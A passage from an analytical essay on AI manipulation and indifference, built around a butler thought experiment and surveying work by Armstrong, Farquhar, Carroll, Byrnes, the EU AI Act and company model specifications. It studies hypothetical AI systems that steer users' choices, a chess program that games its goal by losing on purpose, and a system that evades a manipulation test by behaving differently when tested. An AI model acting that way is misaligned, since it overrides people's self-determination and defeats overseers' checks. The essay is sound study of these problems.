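By serving Petrov a breakfast he likes a little better, the indifferent butler raises the chance of a report from 10 to 40 percent. Armstrong assumes that a report would lead to a launch, so the butler is accepting a much higher risk of nuclear war. By its own scoring, it gives up 28 points. Anyone who prefers this butler must think that leaving Petrov unsteered is worth at least 28 points. Hardly anyone would think so in this case.

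But the indifferent butler has no bias towards war. If Petrov had liked porridge better, it would have served porridge and made war less likely without trying to. Tossing a coin would also avoid steering him, and here it would score 84 on average. The coin toss beats indifference only because Petrov happens to prefer the dangerous breakfast.

A designer could compromise by letting the butler steer only when the gain is large. With a threshold of 20 points, it would serve Petrov porridge, but it would not pick a greeting to get a woman into a job that was 5 points better. This fits the view that self-determination is valuable but that other things can outweigh it. But the butler measures the gain by its own values, so a butler that greatly overrated hospitals would often count a gain as large enough to justify steering.

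### Choosing the baseline

The figure of 0.6 is the chance that Petrov keeps quiet after eggs, so using it treats eggs as the normal breakfast. A designer could just as well treat porridge as normal and use 0.9. The choice makes no difference here, because any fixed chance adds the same amount to both scores and eggs still win by 2 points.

The baseline matters when the value of a breakfast depends on what Petrov decides. Suppose porridge keeps him full for longer, which helps only if he keeps quiet, because then officers will question him until morning. Porridge is worth 12 points if he keeps quiet and 2 if he reports, while eggs are worth 10 either way. If the chance that he keeps quiet is fixed at 0.6, porridge is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8, so the butler serves eggs. If it is fixed at 0.9, porridge is worth 11, so the butler serves porridge.

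Each baseline also comes true. A butler that assumes 0.6 serves eggs, and the chance is then 0.6. One that assumes 0.9 serves porridge, and the chance is then 0.9. So the results would not show the designer which baseline was right. A designer who wanted Petrov to keep quiet could steer him by picking 0.9, and the butler would then serve porridge without giving any weight to what Petrov decides.

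### Ignoring one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn a similar idea into a training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The researchers try to remove any incentive the system has to influence such beliefs, rather than specify which ones it should encourage.

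The method starts from a diagram with arrows running from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the system's reward. Breakfast affects the butler's score along two paths, one through Petrov's enjoyment and one through his decision. A path-specific objective leaves out the path through the delicate part. For each possible action a, the system calculates

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)),

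where U is its usual score, Z is the delicate part of the world, and Z(ā) is how that part would have turned out under a default action ā. Fixing Petrov's chance at 0.6 is the same calculation with eggs as the default.

In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing, and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. So it can respond to where people are without trying to move them. Similarly, an indifferent butler could bring Petrov coffee once he had decided to sit out the alarm. (The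 agent would also walk straight past the person in the river, since removing a bad motive does not supply a good one.)

Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to set the baseline. For the woman choosing between two jobs, the butler could simulate what she would choose if a trusted system were serving her, perhaps one that greets everyone alike. It could also assume that her leanings will change as people's usually do, or that she will keep wanting what she wants this morning. They consider the first method the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of her. Experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step, because nobody can change the breakfast while holding all its later effects on Petrov's mind fixed. So a system must predict people well to ignore its influence on them properly, and the simulated copies of people that researchers have built so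 far would often give it a poor baseline.

Another test of the method used a simulated recommender system, whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. With ordinary training, the system gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. Each of the three baselines slowed the change in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same topics.

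Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if he fumbles with it. Indifference offers the least protection in cases like the story Armstrong used to introduce it, where Petrov is not stable because an ordinary plate of eggs, served with no motive, makes war more likely.

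Side effects can also push people consistently in one direction. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who is most interested in content that also happens to radicalize them. Similarly, if the woman most enjoys a warm greeting, an indifferent butler would greet her warmly every morning, and she would take the hospital job just as if it had steered her. But if she began to lean towards the bank, only a steering butler would try something else, so on Deery and Nahmias's account the indifferent butler has much less control over her choice.

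A simpler approach would be to limit how far ahead the system plans. A butler that planned no further than breakfast would serve Petrov eggs, because his decision that night would be too far ahead for it to consider. But it could still have a reason to choose a greeting for its effect on a decision Petrov was about to make, because that effect would come almost at once.

### Learning what someone wants

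A butler that gives no weight to what the woman decides might still have to find out what she wants. Armstrong worked on this problem with researchers at DeepMind. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child will earn 10 points if banking becomes the goal and 1 point if medicine does. What the child can do depends on what it knows about its parents:

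- *The mother will say banking and the father will say medicine.* The child asks the mother. The learning process is "riggable", because the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.
- *The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what.* Asking either of them reveals something that was already settled. The process is "uninfluenceable".
- *Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say.* The child can't make banking more likely by picking a parent, so the process is "unriggable". But the parents may disagree, so the child's choice can still affect which goal it gets.

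The last arrangement may still be harmful, as another example shows. A coin toss decides whether a chess program will play white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse this goal so that it is for the opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose victory meets the goal, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the goal anyway, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

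A butler that asks the woman which job she wants, and then helps her get it, is in the same position as the child. If she would say "the hospital" after a warm greeting and "the bank" after a curt one, and the hospital job is easier to arrange, the butler has a reason to greet her warmly. Armstrong and colleagues propose making the system's goal depend on what would have happened if it had behaved differently, for example if it had not acted at all. The butler would then aim for whichever job she would have named without its greeting, so it could gain nothing by changing her answer.

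This remedy works well if she already has a preference that the greeting would only distort. If she is undecided and would sincerely give either answer, she is more like the parents who disagree. Applying the remedy then amounts to choosing which parent to ask, and it doesn't reveal what she wants because she has no preference yet.

### People who change anyway

People's preferences also change over time. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of these preferences a system should serve. They imagine Bob, who at first would rate being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 points but rates each one at +100 once he believes them. A system that adds up his ratings as he makes them loses 100 points the first time and gains 100 each time after that, so its total is positive from the third time on.

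The system could use Bob's initial preferences throughout. That would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he started out believing them, the system would keep him believing them, and it would persuade him again if he ever changed his mind.

A system can also change people's preferences while ignoring what those preferences become. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Living as a poet makes him hate it, but the system keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet.

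Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The one closest to Armstrong's proposal evaluates each action by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This would protect Bob if he started out disliking conspiracy theories, but it would not save Derek, whose ambition would have survived if the system had left him alone. It also rules out helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached by themselves, though they may want that help from a tutor or a therapist.

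Their most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. No version of Bob could complain about such a system, but it could never do anything in his case. They find that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence in some cases or are too cautious to be much use.

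Several of these objectives compare what happens when the system acts with what would happen if it did nothing, and Carroll and colleagues accept that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. The idea is reasonably clear for a recommender that someone can switch off. But a butler that does nothing leaves Petrov hungry, and if we instead imagine that there is no butler, we have to work out who would have cooked and what they would have served.

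They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. That is true, but a friend who encourages Derek to write can't foresee how each remark will affect him. Friends' help may be acceptable partly because they know so little about where it will lead.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose nearly the opposite of indifference. Because a system that follows people's intentions can also reshape them, they want it to have a separate goal of preserving people's agency, roughly their long-term capacity to control their own lives. In their simple simulations, AI systems drastically changed simulated people's goals even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Real people may be less malleable, but the result is a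 reason to worry about nudges that are almost powerless individually but all push the same way. They suggest, among other things, a fixed limit on how far an AI may influence values.

The butler could obey a limit of that kind without caring how the woman's life turned out, but a goal of preserving her agency would require it to care. To protect her freedom, it might then steer her away from marrying or training as a surgeon, because both would close off other options.

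### Changing the shopper or changing the system

We could look for signs of steering in what a system does, instead of designing one that has no reason to steer people. A reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposed the blue-shoes test, which checks whether the outcome changes with what the person wants.

Even an honest assistant would fail this test in a shop that stocks only blue shoes, whatever color the customers prefer. We could fix the test by comparing what happens with and without the AI, since the shop would sell only blue shoes either way. But suppose an AI warns a group of foragers that a mushroom is deadly. They all put it down, however much they wanted it, and without the warning they would have eaten it. The revised test would count this warning as manipulation, so it cannot distinguish manipulation from the effects of the truth.

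The test also misses small nudges. If the woman had strongly preferred the bank, a warm greeting would not have changed her mind. Her job therefore still depends on her preferences, and the butler passes, even though it determines her choice whenever she is nearly undecided. The test is better at detecting a butler that is determined to get one result.

For small nudges, a more revealing test would be to vary what the system wants. If Petrov's butler values "no report" at 100, it serves porridge. If its makers change the value to −100, eggs score −50 and porridge scores −82, so it serves eggs. A butler indifferent to the report serves eggs both times. If a system's greetings change when its makers change only which decision it favours, it is choosing the greetings, however mild, for their effect on that decision. The test would not wrongly flag the mushroom warning if the AI would give the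 same warning whatever it wanted the foragers to do. The test is hard to apply to current AI systems because their makers can't set a value this cleanly. They can change a model's instructions, but its training may have given it preferences they don't know about.

Another reader objected that a system could manipulate the people running the blue-shoes test into overlooking the comparisons that would expose it. The reader who proposed the test replied that it was only the best way they had found to think about manipulation, and was never meant to withstand unlimited efforts to get around it. Varying the system's goals has the same limitation, since a capable system might notice the test and behave differently.

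### Telling Petrov about the porridge

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the butler could take its influence into account and still be less manipulative if it told Petrov how each breakfast would affect him. Petrov could then resist any effect he did not approve of.

At its best, this would give the decision back to Petrov. If he learned over breakfast that porridge makes him slower to trust an alarm, he could calmly consider how cautious he wants to be on duty and order his food accordingly. He would be steering himself, much as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

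The reader acknowledged that a large gap in intelligence would limit how much the butler could explain. Petrov's time is also limited. The butler affects him in countless small ways every day, too many for him to hear about, so it must choose which to mention. It must also choose how to describe them, and it can predict how he will react to each description. A butler that wanted him to keep quiet could disclose whatever would have that effect. The experiments with labelled books and announced defaults also suggest that people often go on being influenced after a warning. Disclosure therefore works best when a system is already indifferent to what Petrov decides, which is when it is least needed.

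### Whether there is anything to define

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes sees many advantages in a version of indifference but rejects it. He thinks that the most important use of very capable AI will be to discover unfamiliar truths and explain them to people, and that a system can't do this well unless it cares whether they understand. He wants something like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct their misunderstandings.

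Suppose the butler could tell Petrov that sunlight on clouds sometimes causes false alarms in the satellite system. Hearing this would make his breakfast worse by 1 point and raise the chance that he keeps quiet to 0.95. The indifferent butler gives no weight to the effect on his choice, so it counts only the worse breakfast and says nothing. A rule meant to prevent steering has therefore kept the butler from giving Petrov the best reason he could have for keeping quiet.

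We could allow the system to care about what people understand but not about what they decide. A good teacher can want her students to understand an election without wanting them to vote a particular way. Byrnes replies that beliefs and desires are entangled, so aiming at one means aiming at the other. He is right in Petrov's case, because once Petrov understands that the alarm is false, there is little left to decide. But the woman choosing between two jobs can understand the pay, hours and work of both and still choose either one. A system could explain the jobs as clearly as possible and give no weight to which one she picks. The narrower rule therefore seems workable for choices that depend on what someone values, and much less so for choices that depend mainly on the facts.

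Byrnes's wider doubt, that no definition of manipulation will work, comes from how people apply the word. To decide whether a person was manipulated, they trace the action back to the free will that started it, either that person's or someone else's. An AI that understood the person well enough would find causes behind every decision, so it would have no point at which to stop tracing. Byrnes also observes that people call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. A system that wanted not to manipulate anyone could therefore gradually shift people's standards towards its own goals and regard this as good advice. He points out that humans who learn to influence others mostly do the same.

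A commenter suggested that a definition of non-manipulation must exist. The commenter reasoned that general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into parts, and that a mind whose parts kept rewriting one another's goals would achieve nothing, so any generally intelligent mind must contain some natural form of non-manipulation. Byrnes answered that people keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a part of it. The commenter admitted that one couldn't tell from the argument what the definition would be.

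Byrnes's doubt is a serious objection to training an AI simply to avoid manipulation. It is a weaker objection to the calculation with the fixed chance, which doesn't use the concept of manipulation and needs only a list of the things whose effects the system should ignore, with a baseline for each. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. But a designer can put "which job she takes" on the list without first defining manipulation.

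### The rules that already exist

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules without waiting for a definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if further conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

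This comes closest to the accounts that define manipulation as bypassing reason or hiding the influence, but it also requires harm. It would not cover the butler's greeting. The woman would have chosen differently after a curt greeting, but she still made an informed decision, and a job that suits her does her no significant harm. The Act's preamble does allow for harms that accumulate over time, so a long series of small influences could matter, but only if they left her seriously worse off.

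The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices show how much the harm requirement allows. They discuss a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit habits such as smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm, so the prohibition does not apply. A small, well-meant nudge is even less likely to be prohibited. The harm requirement is defensible in a law that carries very large fines, but it means that the law protects people from harmful manipulation and not from steering itself.

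Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values that the company tries to give its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is a fairly direct rejection of paternalism. The document defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may use evidence and arguments, and it may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

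That definition might not cover a warm greeting, since the woman still thinks her decision through. But Anthropic also considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A butler would find it awkward to tell her that it had compared her likely decisions after six greetings and picked the greeting that led to the hospital. So the constitution probably counts against the greeting, even if the butler means well.

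How firmly it does so is less clear. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests" as well as their intentions. A system confident about the woman's deep interests could use this to excuse a nudge. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, bar the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasizing some points. The rule depends less on what happens in the user's mind than on whose purpose the influence serves, so it is closer to Klenk's account than to the EU's.

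OpenAI's wording would cover a butler that wanted more people to become nurses and chose its greetings accordingly, even if the greetings were gentle. It would probably allow a butler to greet a smoker in whatever way keeps him from smoking, if he has asked for help with quitting, because the agenda is his. The woman's butler is a less clear case if it sincerely believes that the hospital would be better for her and she has never asked for its opinion. OpenAI could reasonably call that an agenda of the assistant's own, since she doesn't share it, but the wording doesn't settle this. The wording also doesn't obviously cover the AI that promoted sponsored books, because its agenda came from the seller, though that AI did rely on selective emphasis.
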